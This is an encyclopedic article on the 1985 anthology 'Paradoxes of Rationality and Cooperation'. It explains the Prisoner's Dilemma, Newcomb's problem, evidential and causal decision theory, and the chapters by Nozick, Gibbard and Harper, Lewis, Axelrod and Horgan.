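# Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation (1985), edited by Richmond Campbell and Lanning Sowden

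## The book and the two problems it is about

*Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation* (1985) is an anthology of philosophical essays on two puzzles about rational choice, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem. Richmond Campbell of Dalhousie University and Lanning Sowden of La Trobe University edited it for the University of British Columbia Press. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people who each choose sensibly both end up worse off than if neither had. In Newcomb's problem, someone chooses whether to take one box or both after a very good predictor has acted on a forecast of that choice, and two plausible principles of rational choice give opposite answers. According to the publisher's description, problems like these arise in many areas, including nuclear disarmament, labour disputes, Calvinist theology and the evolution of disease.

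The book has twenty chapters in five parts. Part one is Campbell's introduction, "Background for the Uninitiated", which runs to about forty pages. In part two, Lawrence Davis, John Watkins, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen discuss whether self-interested people can rationally cooperate. Part three is the longest, with eight chapters on Newcomb's problem and the theory of choice, by Robert Nozick, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Terence Horgan (twice), Ellery Eells (twice), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, and Isaac Levi. Part four has three short chapters on whether the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. David Lewis argues that they are, Jordan Howard Sobel denies that this is true in general, and Davis addresses the question through the symmetry between the players. Part five, by David Braybrooke, Sobel, Robert Axelrod and Russell Hardin, covers dilemmas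 that people face repeatedly or in large groups.

The book combines the papers that started the argument with new replies. At least nine of the nineteen essays had appeared before: Nozick's in 1969, Braybrooke's and Sobel's second (on repeated dilemmas) in 1976, Davis's first in 1977, Gibbard and Harper's in 1978, Lewis's in 1979, Horgan's first and Axelrod's in 1981, and Jackson and Pargetter's in 1983. Most of the others were new, including McClennen's, Levi's, Sobel's answer to Lewis and Eells's answer to Jackson and Pargetter. Nozick's essay was originally thirty-three pages long and is twenty-six here, which could be due to either cuts or smaller type.

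Paul Weirich (1986) reviewed the collection for *Philosophy in Review*. A reviewer in *Noûs* thought the range of views was well chosen and recommended the book "even for the general philosophical reader". The publisher has used that line to advertise the book.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, sit in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the second serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on firearms charges.

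Writers on the game call staying silent "cooperating" (with the other prisoner, not the police) and confessing "defecting". The table below shows the game with points instead of prison terms, where more points are better. Your payoff comes first in each cell.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting does better either way, so it dominates cooperating. The dominance principle is that you should choose an act that does better than its rival in every state of the world. Here the states are the other player's two possible moves. The other player can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

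The argument rests on few assumptions. You only have to know your own payoffs, not what the other player wants or whether the other player is rational. The exact numbers don't matter as long as their order stays the same: from highest to lowest, the temptation to defect alone (5), the reward for joint cooperation (3), the punishment for joint defection (1), and the lone cooperator's payoff (0). The players don't have to be selfish either, because the points can stand for anything they care about. Two people raising money for rival charities could face the same dilemma.

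Ordinary trade has this structure too. In the encyclopedia's example, Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one, and each likes the other's colour better. Each would most like to have both. Whatever the other does, each is better off keeping their own cap, yet both would gain by swapping. This helps explain why Gauthier and other moral philosophers were so interested in the game. If rational people can't manage the swap without someone to enforce it, then much of morality, or at least of promise-keeping, looks irrational.

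The game dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Flood and Dresher were testing John Nash's notion of equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only their own move. Joint defection is the only equilibrium in the one-round game, but the colleagues did not always defect. Nash pointed out that this had no bearing on what would be rational in a single round. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners soon afterwards, for an audience of Stanford psychologists.

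Nash's distinction also divides the anthology. Parts two to four mostly concern a single round between two people, which is the harder case for anyone who hopes to show that cooperation is rational. The essays in part five use the fact that when the same people meet repeatedly, a player can reward cooperation and punish defection in later rounds, so defecting now may leave the defector worse off later. They also deal with larger groups, where the dilemma persists in a form similar to taxation. Say ten people have $10 each, and whatever they put into a common pot is tripled and shared equally. Each dollar put in returns only thirty cents to the person who gave it, so each person does better by giving nothing. But everyone ends up with $30 if all give everything, compared with $10 if nobody gives.

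### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore Radiation Laboratory in California, devised the second puzzle. Nozick heard it in 1963 from Martin Kruskal, a friend of Newcomb's at Princeton. Nozick called it "a beautiful problem" and published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), which became chapter 6 of the anthology.

There are two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes (two-boxing) or only the opaque one (one-boxing). A being with a superb record of predicting people's choices, including yours, has already predicted what you will do. If it predicted that you would take only the opaque box, it put $1 million inside. If it predicted that you would take both, or decide by a coin toss, it left the opaque box empty. You know all of this, and the being has finished its part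 before you choose.

| | The opaque box is empty | The million is in the opaque box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You leave the $1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| You take the $1,000 as well | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

By dominance you should take both boxes, because the million is either there or it isn't, and in each column the bottom row is $1,000 better. In Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Nozick answered readers' letters, including one from a physicist who doubted that the million must be either there or not. Perhaps, he suggested, the box is neither full nor empty until somebody opens it, like the electron that goes through no definite slit in the two-slit experiment. Nozick replied by making the far side of the box transparent and having someone look into it for a week before you choose. The observer certainly knows whether the money is there,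 and adding the observer hardly seems to change your decision.

The other principle is to maximize expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up, and pick the act with the highest total. Here the natural probabilities are conditional ones, the chance of each outcome given that you do the act. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) works the sums for a predictor who is right 99% of the time:

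- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good. If *p* is the chance of a correct prediction, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever *p* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000, that is, when *p* is above 50.05%. Many of Gardner's readers worked out this threshold themselves and thought no puzzle remained, though they were assuming that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. The 99% in these calculations has to be the chance that the being predicted one box given that you take one, and likewise for two. As Levi pointed out, that does not follow from the chance that you take one box given that the being predicted it.

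### When dominance applies

Dominance reasoning sometimes, but not always, fails when the act and the state are correlated. Nozick gave an example using only numbers, which Schmidtz and Wright (2008) discuss in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. One act yields 10 in the first state and 4 in the second, and a rival act yields 8 and 3. The first act dominates. But if the rival act would bring about the first state and the dominant act the second, you are choosing between 8 and 4, and you should take the 8. Leonard Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) set the standard framework, did not exclude such cases from dominance reasoning. Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), dealt with them by using conditional probabilities throughout.

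So one might restrict dominance to cases where the probabilities of the states are the same whichever act you choose, and use conditional expected utility everywhere else. Under that rule you take one box. Nozick was drawn to this position but gave it up because of examples like the following.

A man knows that either S or T is his father. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and T did not carry the gene. The same gene also inclines people towards scholarship. The man somewhat prefers graduate school to professional baseball, but he reasons that choosing graduate school would be a sign that S is his father and that he will die young, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice is evidence about who his father is but has no effect on it.

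Nozick built a second example out of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two prisoners are brothers who share a gene that disposes people either to defect or to cooperate. If one brother defects, he has reason to think that they both carry the gene for defecting, and so that his brother will defect too. With the payoffs above, conditional expected utility favours cooperating once the chance that the brothers act alike exceeds five in seven. Nozick still thought defection was right, because neither brother's choice affects the other's genes or what the other does.

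Nozick concluded from these cases that you should describe the situation in terms of states your act does not affect and, if one act dominates under that description, choose it, even if the act is excellent evidence about which state you are in. Conditional probabilities belong in the calculation when they reflect an act's influence on the states. This rule also excludes a description of Newcomb's problem in which the states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", and neither act dominates. Since the prediction has already been made, your choice determines which of those states holds.

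In the father case and the brothers case, the gene is a common cause of the act and the state, so the two are correlated though neither causes the other. In Schmidtz and Wright's theological version, God has already chosen whom to save and piety is only a symptom of having been chosen, so a person who would rather not be pious gains nothing by being pious. In Newcomb's problem, the common cause is whatever condition you were in when the being made its prediction.

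Nozick acknowledged that a clear case can't force a verdict on an unclear one, because whatever makes the second case less clear might also be a reason to decide it differently. The two cases differ in that the explanation of why the million is in the box refers to your taking one box, since the being expected that, whereas the explanation of the man's parentage doesn't involve his career. Nozick thought this difference explained the appeal of one-boxing but didn't justify it. He also saw a flaw in his example. The man's preference for scholarship should be as good a sign of the gene as his choice of it, so he could learn the bad news before choosing. Defenders of evidential reasoning later emphasized this flaw.

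### Two theories, and Nozick's change of mind

Evidential decision theory is the view that a rational agent maximizes conditional expected utility. Causal decision theory is the view that a rational agent maximizes causal expected utility, which weights each outcome by the probability that it would come about if the act were done. In Newcomb's problem, the first leads to one-boxing and the second to two-boxing. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against someone very like oneself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes, switching from conditional to causal probabilities changes the recommended choice from cooperation to defection. Both theories have drawbacks. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that supporters of the causal theory must accept that a rational agent will sometimes choose an act that is less desirable, in Jeffrey's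 sense, than another available act.

In 1969 Nozick concluded that one should take both boxes, though he found the case for taking one box compelling if the predictor is certain to be right. Schmidtz and Wright doubt even that exception. They imagine a predictor that has no million, never fills the box, and tells everyone so. Everyone then takes both boxes, so the predictor is always right, yet taking both is plainly the right choice.

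By the time of *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) Nozick had stopped backing either principle outright. He had noticed that people's choices move with the amounts. Put $1 in the first box instead of $1,000, and many two-boxers will leave it behind. Put $900,000 there, and many one-boxers will reach for it. Yet dominance is just as valid for a dollar, and at 99% accuracy the conditional calculation still favours one box at $900,000. Nozick concluded that it would be "unreasonable to place absolute confidence" in any single principle for such cases. Reason's *Evolution in Action*, a review of the book, covers the mixed answer he gave instead, which was to score each act by a weighted sum of its causal and its evidential expected utility. (A third term, for what the act symbolizes, can be left aside here.)

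The choice depends on the weights. With the usual amounts and a 99% predictor, one-boxing leads by $979,000 on the evidential calculation, and two-boxing leads by $1,000 on the causal one. Anyone who gives the evidential calculation more than 1/980 of the weight should take one box. If the first box held $900,000 instead of $1,000, the evidential calculation would need about 92% of the weight to favor one-boxing. This fits the way people waver, but Nozick offered no method for finding the right weights, and a convinced causal theorist will ask why the evidential calculation should get any weight at all.

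Nozick reported in 1969 that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was. Newcomb favoured taking one box, according to the blog post *Newcomb's Problem*, which cites an earlier column by Gardner. Of the first 148 readers who sent Gardner a solution, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Most of the rest thought the situation impossible, and five proposed to cheat. Professional philosophers lean towards two boxes. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, as reported in Wikipedia's *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% favoured two boxes, 31.2% favoured one, and the rest chose neither.

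Schmidtz and Wright think much of the disagreement comes from doubt about the story. Nobody who was already walking out with the opaque box would refuse an offer of another $1,000. On their account, people one-box because they can't quite believe that their choice has no effect on what the being did, and with a million dollars at stake that suspicion is reasonable. This is a plausible account of some one-boxers, but it fits less well with those who accept that the contents are fixed and still hold that a rational way of choosing ought to leave you rich. Even some of the two-boxers who wrote to Gardner saw the appeal of that view. They chose both boxes, but they expected to go home with $1,000 and complained that irrational people would do better.

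## The case for taking both boxes and for defecting

Nozick's 1969 rule for Newcomb's problem used dominance when your act doesn't affect the states, and conditional probabilities when it does. Gibbard and Harper's "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility" (1978), chapter 7 of the anthology, replaces this two-part rule with a single calculation. You always maximize expected utility, but with a different kind of probability, and the answer agrees with dominance whenever your act doesn't affect the states.

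### Two kinds of expected utility

Gibbard and Harper called conditional expected utility V and causal expected utility U. For an act A and a state S, V uses the conditional probability P(S | A), and U uses P(A □→ S), the probability that S would hold if you did A.

V measures how good the news would be if you learned that you had done A, and U measures how well A would serve your goals. The two usually rank acts the same way. Learning that you studied for an exam, for example, is good news because studying helps you pass. Gibbard and Harper argued that when the rankings differ, a rational person chooses the act with the highest U.

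Stalnaker (1980) had already proposed the same formula in *Letter to David Lewis*, written in May 1972, just after he discovered Nozick's essay. If an act is evidence for something good but does nothing to bring it about, he wrote, "only an ostrich" would count that evidence as a reason to act. He added that after taking both boxes you should bet that you will not get the million. Had you taken one box, you should have bet that you would get it, but your choice would have changed only the fair betting odds, not what was in the box.

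Stalnaker also showed how the formula handles cases where someone is unsure whether a link is causal. A man deciding whether to smoke thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a gene disposes people both to cancer and to a nervousness that makes them smoke. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers get cancer. Under V, smoking counts as 15 percentage points riskier on either hypothesis. Under U, smoking adds 15 points to his risk if it causes cancer and nothing if the gene does, which averages to 7.5 points.

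In Newcomb's problem your choice doesn't affect the prediction, so the probability *p* that the million would be there if you took one box is the same as the probability that it would be there if you took both.

- One box: U = *p* × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: U = *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *p*. This holds even if the predictor is perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sobel for the point that someone who takes one box is then certain to get the million, but would still have done better by taking both.

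The argument depends on how you read "if I took one box". On a backtracking reading, the past would have been different too. In an example from *Two-boxing is irrational*, a man who always sleeps eight hours got up at eight, and it seems true that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. If you read the conditionals in Newcomb's problem this way, the million would not be there if you took both boxes, so U favours one box just as V does. Gibbard and Harper rule this reading out. They can define U as they like, but the definition alone doesn't show that a rational person should maximize it, and Horgan's defence of one-boxing starts from this point.

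The formula also assumes that there is always a fact about what would happen if you acted. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows what goes wrong when there isn't. Suppose you can pay $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If nothing settles how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. Each gets probability zero, so U for this terrible bet is zero, and the theory permits you to take it. Lewis and others fixed the formula by using conditionals about chances, such as "if I took the bet, the chance of heads would be a half." The repaired versions express the same view and still recommend taking both boxes.

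### Why two-boxers aren't rich

One-boxers reply that they end up with far more money than two-boxers, millions rather than thousands. Gibbard and Harper answer that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and rewards irrational people, irrational people will do well. Two-boxers could not have got the million by choosing differently, because their opaque boxes were already empty.

They also considered a version in which you can see into both boxes. If you see the million, taking both gets you $1,000 more, and if you see an empty box, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. Maximizing V now means taking both boxes, as maximizing U does, because once you have seen the contents your choice is no longer evidence about them. But the being can still fill the box only for people it expects to leave the $1,000 behind, and those people will be richer than everyone who maximizes V. So the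 taunt seems to work against evidential decision theory too.

An evidential theorist can try to separate the case where the box is transparent from the case where it is opaque. In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, Erica, who saw an empty box, says that she and Fred, who saw a full one, had different evidence and so faced different choices. His wealth therefore doesn't show that she was irrational. When the box is opaque, everybody has the same evidence, so she thinks the comparison is fair. A causal theorist will say that it still isn't fair, because one person is choosing between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 and the other between $1,000 and nothing. Whether you accept the taunt depends on whether you compare people who had the same evidence or people who had the same money available.

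Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, took both boxes himself but concluded that the dispute was a standoff. He had hoped to show that, whatever rationality is, a good enough predictor could reward people for lacking it. If so, one-boxers would have to accept Gibbard and Harper's reply. But suppose the being announces that it will leave a million for anyone it expects to make the choice with the lower V:

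- If one-boxing has the lower V, the being rewards one-boxers. One-boxing is then strong evidence of a million, so it has the higher V.
- If two-boxing has the lower V, the same reasoning gives it the higher V.
- If the two are tied, the being never leaves the million, and two-boxing is ahead by $1,000.

Each case contradicts itself, so the being can't carry out the announced policy. When people who maximize V choose, they can never expect the other choice to leave them richer. It is consistent for them to treat the million as a mark of rationality and for two-boxers to deny that it is one. This seems right to me only as a point about consistency, since it leaves open which conception of rationality to adopt.

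If you expect to meet the being next year, causal decision theory recommends becoming the sort of person who takes one box, if you can, because that would cause a favourable prediction. Causal theorists can accept this and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper also described a case that is awkward for their own theory. In *Death in Damascus*, a man meets Death, who says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that the appointment was always in Aleppo. Suppose the man knows that Death follows an appointment book, which someone drew up weeks ago from reliable predictions, and that he will die only if he is in the city listed in the book.

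Suppose the book is right 90% of the time wherever he goes. If he is 90% sure that he will go to Aleppo, the probability that his appointment is there is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. He would then have an 82% chance of surviving in Damascus and an 18% chance in Aleppo, so U favours Damascus. But as he becomes surer that he will stay in Damascus, U comes to favour Aleppo. The two cities tie only when he thinks he is equally likely to end up in either. V has the advantage of staying the same however sure he is, but it gives him no reason to prefer either city, because his chance of surviving is 10% in both.

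In Newcomb's problem, the advice stays the same as you deliberate. As you lean towards taking both boxes, you should become more pessimistic about the million, but taking both still leaves you $1,000 ahead. In the Damascus case, a defender of the theory can say that the man's situation really is unstable, because whichever city he settles on, he will have good evidence that the other was safer. That explains why the advice shifts, but he still has to choose a city. An unpredictable coin toss would give him an even chance of surviving, if he has a coin and the rules allow him to use it.

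Arif Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance" problem (2014) puts more pressure on the theory. The opaque box holds $100 or nothing, the other box is empty, and after choosing you must bet on whether the being predicted you correctly. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the total payoffs:

| Your plan | The being predicted one box | The being predicted two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
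| Take one, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take two, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take two, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

If the being is right 80% of the time, then once you have chosen your boxes, you should bet that it predicted correctly, because that bet gains $5 on average. Yet whatever the being predicted, each plan that ends in that bet does $50 worse than some plan that ends in the other bet. So a causal theorist who decides one step at a time follows a dominated plan, as does an evidential theorist. Ahmed's point was that "you could have done better whatever the being predicted" can't be a decisive objection to one-boxing if it applies to causal theorists too.

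Neal replies that nobody could set up the insurance problem by ordinary means, partly because people who keep changing their minds are hard to predict. I don't find this very reassuring, since the problem is meant to test a principle, and a principle can fail in a case nobody will ever face. But the insurance problem is an objection to relying on dominance everywhere, and doesn't by itself support one-boxing.

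### From the predictor to the fellow prisoner

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, chapter 14 of the anthology, argues that people face Newcomb's problem all the time, though many think nobody will ever meet such a being. He first changes the prisoners' payoffs into money. Each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each gets a million dollars if the *other* leaves the $1,000. Taking the money is defecting, and it dominates, but the prisoners get only $1,000 each if both take it, compared with a million each if both leave it.

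My situation as one of the prisoners has three features. I can take $1,000 or leave it. I may also get a million, but nothing I do now affects whether I get it. And I get it only if you leave your $1,000. Newcomb's problem shares the first two features, but there I get the million only if the being predicts that I will leave my $1,000. Lewis closes the gap in steps:

1. The prediction need not come before the choice. Making it in advance is just one way to ensure that the choice doesn't affect it.
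2. Nobody has to make a prediction at all. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose result could be used to predict my choice.
3. One such process is simulation: put a replica of me in a replica of my situation and see what it does.
4. The replica can be imperfect, and made of anything. Lewis mentions a scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer and beads on an abacus.
5. The replica that is easiest to find is another person in the same position, such as you, my fellow prisoner.

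The third step raises a complication that Lewis doesn't discuss. Neal argues that a nearly perfect simulation of someone's thoughts would be conscious, at least if consciousness depends only on how a mind functions. You then couldn't tell whether you were the person or the simulation, so your choice might determine what goes in the box, and causal decision theory would recommend taking only one box. This doesn't affect the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where you know you aren't the other prisoner.

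The fourth step is about how good the replica has to be, and it matters most because it makes the conclusion apply to ordinary people. Let the million be worth 1 and the thousand be worth *r*. Let *a* be my probability that we act alike given that I take the thousand, and *b* my probability that we act alike given that I leave it.

- V of leaving it: *b*
- V of taking it: *r* + (1 − *a*)

Leaving the thousand has the higher V when *b* > *r* + 1 − *a*, or equivalently when (*a* + *b*)/2 > (1 + *r*)/2. Lewis calls the left side of the second inequality average estimated reliability. With *r* = 0.001 the threshold is 0.5005, the same as for the being in Newcomb's problem. The threshold rises with *r*, and if the smaller sum were worth half the larger one, it would be 0.75. Below the threshold, defecting has both the higher V and the higher U.

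Real people could easily pass the lower threshold. In Neal's version, two embezzlers each decide whether to divert a payment, and one of them, Alice, treats her own choice as a sample of how such people behave. Suppose her prior knowledge is equivalent to having watched some number of similar people, half of whom cooperated. If that number is less than about a thousand, her own choice will shift her estimate of what the other embezzler will do by enough for V to favour cooperating.

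Lewis concluded that anyone who takes both boxes no matter how reliable the predictor is should also defect no matter how alike the prisoners are, because the two opinions are the same. The same holds for taking one box and cooperating. Lewis chose to take both boxes and defect, but his argument doesn't favor either pair. Prisoners' dilemmas are common, so his argument also means that Newcomb's problem can't be ignored as one of what he called "goofball cases".

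### Does every Prisoner's Dilemma qualify?

In chapter 16, Sobel grants that some prisoner's dilemmas, such as one between psychological twins, are Newcomb problems, but he denies that all are. I might be almost certain that you will do what I do without taking my choice as evidence about yours. Say I am 99% sure that I will defect and, for unrelated reasons, 99% sure that you will. Then I am 98% sure that we will act alike. But if I surprised myself and cooperated, I would still be 99% sure that you would defect.

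Sobel is right about this case, but it does little to weaken Lewis's position. Here *a* is 0.99 and *b* is 0.01, so average estimated reliability is exactly 0.5, just under the threshold. Lewis had already noted that such cases produce no conflict between V and U, though he was willing to call them Newcomb problems. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a Newcomb problem has to involve such a conflict.

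José Luis Bermúdez (2013) made a stronger objection. He argued that the dilemma is a Newcomb problem only if the players are confident that they are similar enough to simulate each other. But then they can't take seriously the two outcomes in which they act differently, and without those outcomes it isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. Céspedes (2013) defended Lewis against this in *There are replicas and replicas*. The threshold shows why the objection fails. At a reliability of 0.51, V and U already conflict, and each player would still think it 49% likely that they act differently.

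Bermúdez later argued that the problems differ in kind, because a player in a dilemma faces another chooser and by definition doesn't know that person's choice. Neal calls this "merely a terminological dispute", since it doesn't help the embezzlers decide what to do. I think Neal's own reservation is better. The being in Newcomb's problem studies *you*, whereas your fellow prisoner is no better a guide to you than to anyone else of your type. Neal compares the dilemma to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the million depends on what most people in some population choose.

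This comparison weakens the argument from riches. If you pair embezzlers at random from one population, those who cooperate end up $1,000 poorer on average than those who defect, because both meet equally cooperative partners. If there are several populations and people are paired only within their own, cooperators can end up richer on average. This is because a cooperator is more likely to belong to a cooperative population, but cooperating doesn't move anyone into one.

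Neal also has an example in which evidential reasoning does not lead to cooperation, and so looks less attractive. You are a tolerant and conscientious person who supports the liberal candidate in a large election. Most conscientious people are conservative, and you think your decision about voting is a sign of what other conscientious people will do, but not of what anyone else will do. Maximizing V then means staying at home, because your voting would be a sign of high conservative turnout. A selfish voter who follows causal decision theory may also stay at home, but because voting takes time and one vote is very unlikely to matter. I suspect that evidential reasoning is appealing in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because people approve of the cooperation it leads to.

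### Cooperation when people meet again

If defecting is rational in a single play, cooperation needs another explanation, and the papers in part five of the anthology look for it mainly in repetition. In chapter 19, *The Emergence of Cooperation among Egoists*, Axelrod (1981) studies a population whose members repeatedly play the dilemma in pairs. In *Citation Classic Commentary*, Axelrod (1992) traced his interest in game theory to a concern with international politics and the risk of nuclear war.

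Axelrod began with a computer tournament, which Hofstadter (1983) describes in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*. Game theorists sent in fourteen programs, Axelrod added one that moved at random, and each pair played 200 rounds. Anatol Rapoport's Tit for Tat, the shortest entry, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A rival called Joss played almost the same way but defected without provocation a tenth of the time. Against Tit for Tat, the first such defection set off alternating retaliation, and after Joss's next one both programs defected for the rest of the match.

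A tournament result depends on who enters. (Axelrod found that a more forgiving program, Tit for Two Tats, would have won if anyone had submitted it.) So he also asked when a population that plays Tit for Tat can resist any newcomer. Let *w* be the chance, after each round, that the two players meet again. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player facing Tit for Tat can expect:

- by cooperating throughout, 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)
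- by always defecting, 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)
- by alternating, starting with defection, 5 + 0 + 5*w*² + … = 5/(1 − *w*²)

Against Tit for Tat, cooperating does at least as well as always defecting when *w*, the chance of meeting again, is at least 1/2, and at least as well as alternating when *w* is at least 2/3. Tit for Tat's move depends only on the other player's last move, so if neither of these strategies does better than cooperating, no strategy does. Cooperating is therefore a best reply when *w* is at least 2/3, which means an average of at least three rounds.

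But constant defection is also stable, so cooperation needs a way to get started. At *w* = 0.9, a defector among defectors scores 10 on average, while a lone Tit for Tat player scores only 9 because it loses the first round. Two Tit for Tat players score 30 with each other, though. If a small cluster of Tit for Tat players have just 5% of their meetings among themselves, they average a little over 10 and do better than the defectors around them.

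Cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is consistent with causal decision theory, because defecting now causes the other player to defect later. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem, concluding that you should take both boxes if you play once and one box if you play indefinitely many times. On this view, one-boxers may be imagining a repeated game. That could explain why some people take one box, but not why people do so when they accept that they will play only once.

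It matters whether the players know when a series of dilemmas will end. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Nash had already distinguished games of fixed length from indefinite ones in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Then nothing they do in the round before can affect the last one, so they defect there too, and so on back to the start. This is one reason to be cautious about the hope Braybrooke held out in chapter 17 that neighbours facing a series of dilemmas might learn to trust each other. He thought the general problem insoluble, as his title, "The Insoluble Problem of the Social Contract", indicates. In chapter 18, Sobel was more doubtful that people who simply maximize utility could learn such trust even in a series.

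Hardin's chapter 20, "Individual Sanctions, Collective Benefits", turns to large groups, where Tit for Tat works poorly because it also punishes people who cooperate. In the earlier example of ten people and a common pot, anyone who stops contributing in order to punish one free-rider also costs each of the eight others thirty cents per dollar withheld. A fine would hurt only the free-rider. Giving a dollar costs the giver seventy cents after their share comes back, so any fine above seventy cents for each dollar withheld makes contributing the better choice. But collecting fines takes effort, and each member would rather leave it to someone else.

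## The defence of evidential reasoning, one-boxing and cooperation

Some defenders of evidential decision theory do not endorse one-boxing, which others defend without relying on that theory. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, writes that evidential theorists can either defend one-boxing or try to show that their theory recommends taking two boxes. Jeffrey, who built the theory, did not defend one-boxing. He thought causal decision theory gave the right answer, according to the *Preface to this edition* (2016), written for a reissue of Eells's book on the subject.

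Horgan defends taking one box, while Eells argues that evidential reasoning leads to taking both. Davis defends cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma on a different ground, the similarity of the two players.

### Horgan's argument for one box

In chapter 8, "Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem" (1981), Horgan accepts that you should ask what would happen if you took one box, as Gibbard and Harper do when calculating U, but gives a different answer. As thiagovscoelho (2025) explains in *Against Newcomb*, Horgan drew on Lewis's view that "if" statements of this kind are vague. Most contexts call for a standard reading, but a few call for the backtracking reading that Gibbard and Harper rule out.

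Suppose you are going to take both boxes, the being foresaw this, and the opaque box is empty. To work out what you would get if you took only the opaque box, you have to give up either the fact that it is empty or the fact that the being predicted correctly. On the standard reading, the box is still empty and the being made a mistake, so you would get nothing. On the backtracking reading, the being still predicted correctly and so foresaw that you would take one box, which means you would get the million.

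Horgan argued that the backtracking reading is right for this decision, because you have excellent reason to think that the being predicted correctly and no separate information about what is in the box. On the standard reading, you weigh outcomes that you are almost sure will not happen, such as walking away with $1,001,000. On the backtracking reading, U agrees with V. Horgan added that when the being is certain to be right, the contents of the box depend logically on your act, and this seems to matter more than the lack of causal dependence.

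A causal theorist will say that this begs the question. Ignoring an outcome because you don't expect it to accompany your act is already choosing by V, and the two sides disagree about whether to choose by V. But the causal theorist also begs the question by insisting on holding the contents of the box fixed, since this assumes that a rational person holds fixed whatever the act can't influence.

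In chapter 12, "Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate", Horgan set out two arguments that both start from the idea that you should compare only outcomes within your power. They concern the case where the being is certain to be right:

- **For two boxes:** If the million is there, you have the power to get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. If it isn't, you have the power to get $1,000 or nothing. Either way the better outcome comes from taking both.
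- **For one box:** You know that the prediction is right, and you know this without knowing what you will choose. So you lack the power to make the being wrong. You do have the power to take both boxes and get $1,000, and the power to take one and get $1,000,000. The better outcome comes from taking one.

In the first argument, what you have the "power" to get depends on what is already in the box, while in the second it depends on what you know about the being. Neither side can show that its sense is the relevant one without relying on the reading of "if" that the other side rejects, which is why the dispute looks like a stalemate. But the one-boxer's argument has a weak step from "you won't prove the being wrong" to "you can't", since nothing stops a person whose box is full from picking up both boxes.

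Horgan returned to the problem decades later in a third essay, reprinted after the other two in *Essays on paradoxes* (Horgan 2017). This essay drops the "if" statements and relies on what Horgan calls act-independent knowledge, which doesn't rest on evidence about which act you will perform. In Newcomb's problem, you know in this way that your choice will very probably match the prediction. Horgan concluded that you may therefore disregard the outcomes in which it doesn't, but could not show that you must. By then Horgan thought Newcomb's problem was a "deep antinomy of practical reason", a conflict between two principles that both belong to rationality.

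thiagovscoelho replies that nobody could have such knowledge. To know that your act will match the prediction, you would have to know what the prediction was and what you will do. This seems too strict. You can know that two copies of today's newspaper carry the same headline before you have read either. thiagovscoelho allows that a known mechanism could link prediction and act, but argues that the link gives you no such knowledge if your deliberation is still open. Yet if the being has been right about thousands of people who also deliberated, its record covers people in your position.

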